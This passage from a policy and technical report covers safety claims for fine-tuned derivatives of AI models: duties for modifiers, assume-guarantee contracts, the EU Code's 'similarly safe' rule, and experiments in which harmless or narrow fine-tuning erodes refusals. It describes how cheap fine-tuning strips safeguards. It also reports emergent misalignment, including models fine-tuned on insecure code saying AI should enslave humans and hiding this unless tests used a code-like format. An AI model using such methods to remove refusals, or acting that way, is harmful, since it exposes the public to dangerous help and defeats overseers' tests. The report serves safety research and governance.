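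The clinic answers to its patients, who can complain, go elsewhere or sue. The target of a phishing email has no such relationship with whoever modified the model that wrote it, and often can't find out who that was. Gomes notes that legal liability gives commercial companies a reason to be careful but leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed. Even a modifier a court could identify might be far too small to pay for the damage from a serious attack. This is the strongest reason not to rely on modifiers alone. As modifiers who obey the rules behave better, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from those who don't obey them.

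### Duties for only the riskiest modifiers

Because modifiers are so numerous and varied, Williams and colleagues propose regulating very few of them. Ideally, they write, a modifier should have duties only if its change has created an unacceptable risk, or is likely enough to, and only if regulating the modifier would meaningfully reduce that risk. They consider signs a regulator could use to identify such cases, and the table lists six of the main ones.

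| Possible criterion | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the modifier | Easy to measure; targets those with most resources | Poor guide to risk |
| Control of the weights | Targets those better able to reduce risk | Burdens users of open models; misses changes made through hosted services |
| Computation used for the change | Easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards; modifiers can stop just below the limit |
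| Training data on weapons-related subjects | Targets fine-tuning more likely to add some risks | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Changes to safety features | Fairly good guide to some risks | Doesn't capture how large the change was |
| Marked gain in capability | Good guide to some risks | Someone must first make and test the model |

The easiest criteria to apply tend to be poor guides to risk. A gain in capability is a better guide, but measuring it involves much of the testing that the duty was supposed to require.

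Their proposal would therefore impose duties on a modifier only if the original model was itself regulated and the modifier met one of two further conditions. The modifier must have intentionally or knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or have had some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. These reasons might include a warning from the developer, a large gain in skill at tasks relevant to high-risk fields, or heavy use of computation. Someone who removed the safeguards might be exempt if the developer had already shown that the model was harmless without them.

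A modifier that met the test would have to register with the authorities and describe the change and its purpose. It would also have to show that the change had not raised risk to an unacceptable level, or that it had dealt with the increase, for example by confining the model to a restricted environment.

Williams and colleagues would set the computation limit very high at first, perhaps at 10 percent of the threshold that brings original developers under regulation. If that threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk, the limit would be 10²⁴. A workstation performing 50 trillion operations a second for six hours, about as long as the Seoul hospital's training run, would reach roughly 10¹⁸, or a millionth of the limit. This criterion would therefore not cover hospitals and clinics, but it would also miss someone who stripped a model's safeguards with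 little computation, so the proposal has a separate criterion for that.

The rule could help against people who publish stripped models under their own names, since a regulator could act against them. But it couldn't protect anyone from a modifier who ignored the duty to register and whom the authorities never found.

Williams and colleagues want governments to watch for harm from modified models before imposing these duties. They found surprisingly few verified examples of such harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause. Waiting makes sense for frequent, limited harms, which would show up in records if someone kept them, but it is a poor plan for a rare catastrophe because the first clear case would come too late.

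The clinic would fall outside the proposal because it used little computation and did not knowingly alter any safeguards. If its training had accidentally weakened the model's refusals, nobody would have a duty to find out. That may be acceptable while ten therapists use the model only to draft notes, because weak refusals matter little when no one makes dangerous requests. It would be harder to accept if the clinic posted its version online for others to use.

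The proposal also gives modifiers a reason not to test their models. The duties can apply once a modifier knows of a problem, so a clinic that tested its model's refusals and found them weaker could be worse off legally than one that never tested. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar incentive among developers, who may prefer not to discover how much harm their models could do, and recommend that outsiders lead such tests. A regulator could instead require a basic check from every modifier, but that would bring back the burden on small organisations that the proposal was meant to avoid. A specific warning from the developer about which changes could weaken the refusals would burden the clinic much less, and the clinic could not easily claim to have missed it.

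## The view that a claim can carry conditions for deployers to meet

On a third view, the developer states what will remain true of its model and under what conditions, and the clinic shows that its version meets those conditions. Engineers who build ships, cars and factories already write claims of this kind, and AI developers could borrow their methods.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair, K = (A, G), where A is a set of assumptions about everything outside a component and G is a guarantee about what the component does. The component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever all the assumptions in A hold. The component's builder shows that G follows from A, and the integrator, who fits the component into a larger system, shows that A is true there.

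Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context*, write such contracts for factories with driverless carts. Under each contract, a component must provide a property with a stated confidence if a condition holds. For example, a pressure sensor might have to give the air pressure to within 0.1 percent, with 99 percent confidence, if the temperature is above −20°C. The maker knows that the sensor performs worse in extreme cold, but doesn't know how cold a particular factory gets or what would happen there if a reading were wrong. The integrator has to find that out.

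Under this definition, the sensor can give useless readings at −30°C without breaking its contract, because the contract doesn't cover that temperature. A supplier could therefore protect itself by writing assumptions that no customer meets. If an AI developer guaranteed its model's refusals only on condition that nobody fine-tuned the model, the claim might be true but would be worthless to the clinic.

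### Modular assurance cases

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) uses contracts to split a large safety case into modules that different people can write. Its example is a system with three components. McGeorge and Glomsrud work for DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment.

The engineers first write a contract for the system and for each component. The system's contract is ({A₁, A₅}, G₁), which means the system delivers G₁ if A₁ and A₅ hold. The engineers then work out what makes each assumption true. The third component, for instance, guarantees G₄, which is enough to make A₅ true. McGeorge and Glomsrud call this kind of link a refinement, and the example has four.

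The engineers then write one module for each contract and one for each link. A contract's module contains the argument that the contract's guarantee holds if its assumptions do, and the experts who write it need to understand only their own component. A link's module contains the argument that what one party guarantees is what another party assumes. The example needs eight modules, and if all eight arguments are sound, they justify confidence in G₁.

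This structure saves work when something changes. If the engineers replace the third component, they write a new module for it and check that its guarantee still makes A₅ true. They can leave the system's own module alone because it relies on A₅, not on any particular component. In general, engineers can reuse a module without further checking if its assumptions are unchanged. This would suit a developer whose model has thousands of derivatives, because the developer could write its part of the argument once and each modifier could add a short part.

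Modules also help when the parties want to keep information from each other. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes the same engineers' attempt to write a single safety case for an autonomous ferry. They gave up because the argument had too many interdependent claims and because some of the companies that shared responsibility for the ferry did not want to share the details. In the modular version, the motion-planning software assumes that it has a valid route and a safe minimum distance from obstacles. The ferry's deployer guarantees both, and this guarantee is in the same table as those of the navigation components.

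### Car parts built for an unknown vehicle

Carmakers face a problem more like the clinic's, because their suppliers often design a part before anyone knows which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier develops the part using assumptions about the vehicle and the safety requirements the part must meet. The integrator later compares these assumptions with the real vehicle and analyses the effect of any mismatch.

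In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues tried this with software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a construction vehicle with a large bucket. Some of their contracts are strong, meaning that every vehicle must meet them. One requires the integrator to set a speed limit of at most 20 kilometres an hour and guarantees that the software will switch itself off above the chosen limit.

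Other contracts are weak, meaning they apply only in some vehicles. One guarantees that the arm will stop within 0.04 radians of its target. It assumes that the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians and that the machinery deviates by no more than 0.01, which leaves 0.01 for software error. A giant loader used on closed construction sites doesn't meet these assumptions, but its work doesn't require that precision. A smaller loader often works in public places and needs the guarantee, so its makers fit a better sensor and protect the stored target position against corruption. Similarly, a lower refusal rate might be tolerable while ten therapists use the clinic's model, but not if the clinic offered it to the public.

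The supplier of such a part also delivers a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry's association, defines this as a description of the constraints and required activities for using the part. In one manual, Microchip tells carmakers that they must fulfil all the assumptions it made when it analysed how its chips could fail. A carmaker that can't fulfil one must show that another solution works about as well or that the assumption is irrelevant to its product. If it can't show either, it must estimate how much the failure rate will rise. If the carmaker does none of these, Microchip's analysis is not valid for that product.

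*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, can pass on information but can't allocate responsibility between a developer and those who build on its model. It proposes a safety card, backed by standard use policies and licences, that would record a model's ancestry, the origin of its safety training and the results of safety tests. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) similarly argues that developers should state whether, and under what conditions, their models suit high-risk uses. Microchip's manual usefully goes further than either proposal by including instructions for the customer to follow when a condition fails.

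A carmaker puts a chip into a new setting without rewiring it, but the clinic changes the model's weights. Šljivo and colleagues write that engineers who modify a component must reassess all its contracts. The clinic therefore needs a reason to think that the developer's guarantee still holds after training.

### Three ways a claim can carry over to a derivative

Sometimes a modifier can prove that the change does not affect a claim. If the change is small, the modifier can instead repeat a test and show that the result is still within a set margin. Otherwise the modifier has to make a new argument for the claim.

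Researchers have produced proofs of this kind for small networks. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) worked with a one-tenth-scale car that steers by camera images. Their safety claim is that for every input x in a set D_in, the network's output f(x) is in a safe set D_out. For each layer of the network, the original proof gives a region that contains all the values the layer can produce from those inputs. These regions are labelled S₁ to Sₙ, and the last one, Sₙ, lies inside D_out.

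Cheng and Yan check whether the fine-tuned network's first layer still sends every input into S₁, its second layer sends everything in S₁ into S₂, and so on to D_out. If every check succeeds, the old claim holds for the new network. Each check involves only one layer, so they can all run at once. In the best case, reusing parts of the old proof cut the time to 0.16 percent of the original.

The method works because the regions have some slack. In one example, the proof requires a value to stay between 0 and 12. After Cheng and Yan slightly widened the range of inputs, a rough estimate put the maximum at 12.4, too high for the proof to hold. An exact calculation gave 6.2, so the proof still held.

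*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) also reuses an original network's proof to speed up the proof for an updated one. But Cheng and Yan note that exact methods fail on large networks. Language models present a more basic difficulty, because a proof would need D_in to be the set of all dangerous requests and D_out to be the set of all answers that count as refusals, and it is hard to see how anyone could define either set mathematically.

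Some narrower claims about a language model can carry over with near certainty. If the clinic detaches its adapter, it has the base model back and can confirm this by comparing the files. A filter that screens requests before they reach the model will block the same requests whatever the weights are. And if the developer has shown that no version trained within a budget b exceeds a given capability ceiling, the clinic needs to show only that its training stayed within b.

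The refusal claim will usually need a repeat test, or regression test. Suppose the developer guarantees that a derivative will refuse at least 98 percent of dangerous requests, one point below the base model's 99. The pass mark must be above 98 percent, because a worse version might score 98 by luck. If the clinic runs 1,000 requests and accepts at most a 5 percent chance of passing a version whose true refusal rate is 98 percent, the version can answer no more than 12 of them. But a version that still refused 99 percent would fail this test about one time in five. With 2,000 requests, the limit is 29, and that version would fail only about one time in fifty.

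A refusal test can also mislead if training has damaged the model. A version that could no longer write a coherent paragraph couldn't give dangerous instructions, so it might look safe. The clinic should therefore measure what its version can do as well as what it refuses, as the title of *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) advises.

Anyone who modifies a model needs a new argument for a safety claim when the change is large or is aimed at what the claim is about. For instance, a laboratory that trained a model on virology papers to make it better at virology could not rely on the developer's evidence that the model was weak in that subject. The laboratory could use the developer's documents as background but would have to do its own testing.

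### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's final Code of Practice already has a rule that works much like a regression test. Under Appendix 2 of its safety chapter, a company can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company applies this rule to each systemic risk separately, so a model could qualify for less work on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the Code's third draft, had welcomed a measure to avoid duplicated effort on derived models.

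The reference model must have passed the Code's full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report on it. A model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can qualify without meeting these requirements. In both cases, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risk is unacceptable.

The company must also have enough visibility into the reference model, including its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Samwald and colleagues presume that a company has this visibility for its own models. For another developer's model, they presume it only if the company has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the weights. Downloading an open model's weights doesn't provide the training data or the results of internal tests. A developer updating its own model can therefore use the rule more easily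 than an outside modifier can.

The new model then has to meet three criteria. The company must foresee no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has risen. A company whose model qualifies need not bring in outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly update to the AI Office.

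The benchmark criterion suits capability claims better than behaviour claims, because a derivative that had lost its refusals could score the same as its base on tests of skill. The criterion about differences covers behaviour and safeguards, but mainly differences the company knows about, so a company that had never tested refusals might satisfy it. Samwald and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring a wider safety margin where information is missing.

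If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. In contract terms, the guarantee assumes that the reference is safe, and the six months are a grace period if that assumption fails. Six months is reasonable if the problem is a missing document, but very long if someone has discovered that the reference model can help make a weapon. Another measure in the Code may bring action sooner, because it requires a company to update its report within a reasonable time after learning of something that materially undermines its safety argument, such as that a condition listed in the report has occurred.

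### A contract for the clinic

The Code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, so the clinic would need its own contract. Here is an example in the form that Hodge and colleagues use. If the five conditions in the table hold, the clinic's version shall refuse at least 98 percent of requests about subjects the developer lists as dangerous, with 95 percent confidence.

| Condition | What the clinic must do | What lapses if it fails |
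|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Train one adapter of rank 16 or less on the named base model, with at most 1,000 redacted notes; do no merging or direct editing | The whole guarantee, until the clinic argues it afresh |
| Tests to repeat | Run the developer's 2,000 test requests on every new version, in the form that the therapists will use | The guarantee for the untested version; the last version that passed keeps it |
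| Pass mark | Use a version only if it answered at most 29 of the requests; try no more than two candidates per update | The guarantee for the version that failed |
| Safeguards to keep | Leave the request filter on and give access only to the therapists | Claims about the whole system; the model's own refusal rate still stands |
| Duty to report | Tell the developer within ten days about a failed test or a dangerous answer, and act on its warnings | The guarantee for later versions |

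The clinic has to test the version in the form the therapists will use, because quantizing the model after the test would change its weights again. The limit on candidates prevents the clinic from training repeatedly until a version passes by luck. A version whose true refusal rate is 98 percent has about a 4 percent chance of passing. If the clinic tried five such versions, the chance of at least one passing would be nearly 20 percent.

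The clinic does the testing, and the developer guarantees that the test is reliable for changes of this kind. A version might refuse all 2,000 test requests and still answer dangerous ones that are worded differently. To rule this out, the developer would have to train many adapters of the permitted size on many kinds of notes, put the ones that passed through much harder testing, and show that they still refused. The clinic could not do this research, but the developer could do it once per base model for all its customers.

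The contract could also give the clinic a reason to test, because an untested version has no guarantee. The clinic has this reason only if someone, such as an insurer or a regulator, asks it for a guarantee. Under the rules that Williams and colleagues propose, by contrast, a clinic that looked for problems could end up with more duties than one that didn't.

Reports from the clinic would show the developer where its test was failing. The Code has a weaker version of this duty, under which companies must tell modifiers and others how to report serious incidents. The developer also needs to warn the clinic about problems it finds. As Tse and colleagues point out, a fix to an open-weight model reaches derivatives only if the people who made them choose to adopt it, so the contract makes acting on warnings a condition.

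The developer would also need to know which guarantees a new problem affected. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which applies contracts to AI agents, describes a safety argument that links each assumption to the party responsible for it. If a payment company changes its access policy, engineers can follow the links to every contract that relied on the old policy. A developer that found a fault in its 2,000 test requests could trace the affected guarantees in the same way, if it had recorded which customers used the requests.

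### What makes a condition good

A good condition must meet three requirements: the deployer can check whether it has met the condition, the condition is sufficient for the guarantee when combined with the others, and someone can notice if the deployer breaches it.

The clinic can easily check a limit of 1,000 notes by counting them, but a rule that training must not make the model less safe is much harder to check and only restates the guarantee as a condition.

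To test whether conditions are sufficient, McGeorge and Glomsrud suggest asking whether the guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions were true. An AI developer might write the condition "do not train on harmful data", which fails this test on its own. The clinic would comply fully, because its notes contain nothing harmful, but harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that this weakening is a structural property of fine-tuning. The condition still rules out some deliberate attempts to remove refusals, but the developer has to combine it with a test of the fine-tuned model.

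Breaches are hardest to notice when the model is open-weight. If a therapist turned off the clinic's filter, the developer would not know, so the clinic would have to detect the breach itself.

Software could help with this. *Digital Dependability Identities* (2021) describes conditional safety certificates that a machine can read and evaluate while a system is running. The clinic's software could refuse to load an adapter that didn't match the tested file, or stop working when the filter was off. This would catch staff mistakes but wouldn't stop a determined person who rewrote the software.

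Conditions don't stop a modifier who wants to remove the refusals. When a modifier breaks the conditions, the developer has still kept its side of the contract, but the public has no protection. Conditions therefore suit claims that cooperative deployers rely on, such as the clinic's refusal rate. If a developer claims that its open-weight model can't help anyone make a weapon, that claim must hold even if nobody meets any conditions.

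### Do neural networks have the parts that contracts need?

Contracts were designed for systems with separable parts, which a neural network may not have. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) warned that most of the usual system safety techniques could not be used on a vehicle controlled end to end by machine learning, and recommended that the standard allow machine learning only inside individual components. The later *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024) covers the general principles of machine learning but does not focus on the details of deep neural networks.

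Fine-tuning makes the difficulty worse, because the clinic can't preserve the refusals by leaving one part of the model alone. An adapter keeps the original weights W₀ fixed, but the model computes with W₀ + BA, so its behaviour can still change.

Some researchers have looked for a part of the weights to protect. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs* describes one such method, SafeLoRA, which compares a model's weights before and after the training that taught it to follow instructions and refuse requests. It treats the difference as the part that matters for safety and corrects an adapter that departs too far from it. A contract could require this method, but only if the developer released the weights from before that training.

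Two other papers give reasons to doubt that protecting weights is enough. According to *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), constraining the weights alone can't stop shifts in a model's activations, the values it computes while processing a request. The patterns involved in safety are not neatly separate from the rest, and fine-tuning may reorganise them.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) finds that training tends to curve towards directions that harm safety, even when it starts in a harmless one. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the minimum damage by sixteen. If the clinic tested its model halfway through training and found little damage, it could not assume that the second half would do as little.

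Defenders of contracts can reply that components need to be separate from one another but don't need to be separable inside. McGeorge and Glomsrud specify what each component assumes and guarantees, and leave experts on that component to argue that the guarantees follow from the assumptions. The clinic can treat the whole language model as one component, and the filter, the access controls and the therapists who check the notes as others. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommended a similar approach.

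The reply works well for a clinic that uses the base model unchanged, but less well for one that has retrained it, because the developer's evidence is then about a component the clinic no longer has. The illustrative contract addresses this by requiring a test of each new version as a whole, so the reliability of the guarantee depends on the quality of that test.

The clinic would also have to test the assembled system. *Digital Dependability Identities* concedes that safety is not purely modular, so safe components don't always make a safe whole. For example, a filter on the model's answers might catch something in the base model's full sentences but miss it in the clinic's shorthand.

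## Do claims about behaviour survive ordinary fine-tuning?

The contract outlined for the clinic requires a refusal test after every round of training. The test is useful only if training on harmless notes can change how a model responds to dangerous requests. Experiments since 2023 show that training on harmless data can do this, although some fine-tuned models still refuse such requests, and researchers can only partly explain the difference.

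### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories before and after training, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

They first trained the models on openly harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent and Llama's from 0.3 to 50 percent. This is the 20-cent experiment that Gomes cites. None of the training requests appeared in the test, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

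The researchers then used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Dolly reduced safety slightly less. Larger learning rates and smaller batches, which make training less stable, generally made the safety loss worse.

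Fine-tuning also weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than refusals about other subjects, so an overall refusal rate can hide a large fall in one subject.

### Harmless data that does more damage

Some harmless data damages a model's safety behaviour much more than other harmless data. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) used recordings of factual questions to train adapters for three models that take speech as input. They then tested the models with 520 spoken harmful requests.

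One of the models, Kimi-Audio, originally complied with 4.6 percent of these requests. The researchers used its audio encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers, to pick the quarter of the harmless questions most similar to harmful requests. Training on those questions raised compliance to 58.1 percent. Training on a random quarter of the questions raised it by less than one point, a random half lowered it slightly, and a random three-quarters raised it by 28 points.

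A person reading the questions could not have picked out the damaging ones. One encoder placed a question about when the polio vaccine was developed very close to a request for help hacking a company's network.

Roh and colleagues also checked whether training had simply broken the model. They tested a version of Kimi-Audio trained with a different set of questions, after its harmful compliance had risen by 61 points. Its accuracy on a reasoning test had fallen only from 63.7 to 58.4 percent. A clinic that checked only whether its model still did its job could easily miss such a rise in harmful compliance.

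Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, suggest one reason why harmless datasets differ in their effects. Models sometimes refuse a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. Training a model to answer such requests may teach it to refuse less often in general. The researchers built a dataset of these requests with harmless answers, and an automated content filter flagged none of it.

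After this training, Llama-3.1-8B's average harm score on dangerous requests was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.1 after training on ordinary harmless data and 4.6 after training on openly harmful data. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the subjects and answers the same and varied only how often the model had initially refused the requests. As that refusal rate rose from 6 to 88 percent across four datasets, the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03.

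Initial refusals alone were not enough to cause the damage. Two other datasets provoked refusals at almost the same rate, 91 and 94 percent. One contained a simple cue that let the model learn a narrow exception, and after training on it the model answered only 5 percent of dangerous requests without a refusal phrase. After training on the other, which had no such cue, it answered 69 percent without one. These were single training runs, but the gap is large.

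A clinic could create data like this by accident. If the base model tends to avoid discussing a child's injuries, and the clinic's notes train it to discuss them, it might also become less likely to avoid other topics. Wang and colleagues did not test clinical notes, so this is only a possibility.

### Shallow alignment

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow alignment.

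Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once an answer has started that way, a refusal is the natural continuation, even for a model that has had no safety training. The version of Llama-2-7B from before post-training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1 percent when researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

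Developers' training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example refusals don't start with half of a harmful answer, so the training data contains no examples of recovering from a bad start. Developers also train models by scoring their answers, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scoring doesn't teach it to stop partway through a harmful answer.

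Fine-tuning also changes the model's predictions most at the opening tokens of an answer. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the model was worst at predicting the first tokens of the answers, so they caused the largest corrections to its weights. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent after six updates.

That experiment used harmful data, and the researchers say only that shallow alignment is a likely cause of the damage from harmless data. The connection is plausible because almost any set of helpful answers trains a model to open with something other than a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) cites the 2024 work and still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

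### The Alignment Instability Condition

Shallow alignment describes where in an answer the damage appears, but doesn't explain why training on a task such as arithmetic should affect the weights behind refusals at all.

A model's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and its refusals depend on only ten directions in that space. A step in a random direction would have about a billionth of its squared length in those ten directions, so harmless training should almost never disturb the refusals.

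*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* tries to explain why it does. Its Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Refusals depend on a few sensitive directions, along which small movements change the model's behaviour sharply.
- Fine-tuning starts out almost perpendicular to these directions.
- The path of training bends towards them, because the best direction for learning the new task changes as the weights change.

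Similarly, a car that starts out parallel to a cliff edge with its wheels turned slightly towards it is safe at first, but approaches the edge at an increasing rate.

The growth law follows from a standard approximation. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and g the gradient, the direction in which error on the new task rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. Let H be the matrix that describes how g changes as the weights move. After a short training time t:

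θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, because g starts out nearly perpendicular to them. The second term does have one, and it grows with t². Let γ be the minimum size of that component of Hg, weighted by how sharply behaviour changes along it. The weighted movement into the sensitive directions is then at least about ½γt². The damage is roughly half the square of this movement:

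damage ≳ ⅛ γ² t⁴

Here, damage means the average fall in the log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals of dangerous requests. The refusal rate may follow a different curve.

The theorem about damage, as stated, allows an error as large as the cube of the total distance moved. That distance is roughly proportional to t at first, so the error could be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The derivation of the fourth-power law therefore needs a further reason to think the error is small.

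The paper's main experiments test other parts of the theory. They confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. When training could change all the weights, a measure of how far it had moved the model in those directions mostly distinguished damaging datasets from safe ones. The measure worked poorly for adapters, which the clinic uses, and calculating the bending took too much computation. The theory may explain why harmless training causes harm, but the clinic couldn't use it to predict its model's refusal rate.

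### The routing account

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. A model learns about harmful subjects in pre-training, and safety training then teaches it to refuse requests it recognises as harmful. In their view, harmless fine-tuning leaves this recognition intact but disrupts the late stage of processing that turns it into a refusal.

Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. To see what had changed, the researchers examined a version that had received extra safety training. After the same fine-tuning, its internal signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and became stronger.

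The damage was also easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers to zero. In the version with extra safety training, starting each answer with a refusal phrase reduced the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without any further training. This fits well with shallow alignment and would be hard to explain if the model had forgotten which requests were harmful.

Another piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97 percent of the safe model's preference for refusing. But a model calculates its next token almost directly from that state, so the copy would carry over most of the difference between the two models no matter where in the network it arose.

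In both the routing account and the Alignment Instability Condition, refusals depend on a few directions, but the two differ on how sharply behaviour changes along those directions before fine-tuning begins. The condition assumes that the change is already sharp. Guo and colleagues found that safety training had made the directions about a hundred times flatter in most layers, and that harmless fine-tuning then made the final layer eleven times sharper. Part of the conflict may be about scale, since a direction can become much flatter and still be sharp enough to matter.

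*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* presents the fragility as a built-in feature of training, whereas Guo and colleagues stress how easily a developer can reverse the damage. Both could be right. Even an easy repair helps the clinic only if someone tests the model and finds the damage.

The audio experiments give the routing account some support. In Audio Flamingo 3, another model that Roh and colleagues tested, training on speech reduced a late-layer refusal signal by about 80 percent, although the audio encoder had not changed.

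### Emergent misalignment

Besides refusals, behaviour claims can cover matters such as whether a model gives honest advice. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could change how it behaves in unrelated areas, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

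Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning about it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, was about 50 percent.

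The control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained simply to comply with harmful requests. A third group learned from the same flawed code, but the users in its training data had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. These models also seemed normal. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the answers mattered more than the code itself.

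*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats emergent misalignment as an erosion of earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a model that had only been pre-trained and had no safety training to lose.

A refusal test can miss emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. But training on other narrow datasets can weaken refusals. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, an adapter trained on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.2-3B's harm score on openly harmful requests from 1.11 to 4.71 out of 5.

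In the latest replications, ordinary test questions can also fail to reveal the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the usual questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rates rose to 25 and 43 percent. With only 20 percent insecure code, they were still 22 and 31 percent.

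Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1. They also revised the result of one of the original controls, finding that GPT-4.1 models trained on flawed code for teaching purposes became misaligned when the test questions mentioned such purposes. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour made models trained on insecure code look safe on standard questions but didn't remove the misalignment.

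The form of the test also matters for models that process images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B on 1,500 pictures of faces paired with racist comments. The model then scored 71 out of 100 for misalignment on unrelated questions about images and 41 on text questions. With a much smaller adapter, the scores were 39 and 1, so a text-only test would have detected almost no misalignment. Although the title refers to agents, the model only answered questions and had no tasks to carry out.

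These experiments used deliberately bad data, unlike the clinic's notes. The clinic's risk would come from a consistent fault in the notes, such as unsafe advice that nobody had corrected. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, although most of that work used AI-written text. Betley and colleagues mention one study that used incorrect answers written by people, and there the misalignment was closely tied to incoherence.

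Checking the data might not reveal the fault either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned when trained on number sequences that a misaligned model wrote, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A clinic that used AI-written notes as training data would have to consider which model wrote them as well as what they contained.

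### Fine-tunes that left refusals intact

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but its results and those of other studies include exceptions. In the table, percentages show the share of harmful requests the model complied with, and scores run from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful).

| Model | Harmless training | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
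| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 general examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 general examples, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 general examples, adapter | 6.2% | 44.8% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 maths problems, adapter | 1.11 | 1.10 | *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 maths problems, adapter | 1.24 | 3.63 | *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* |
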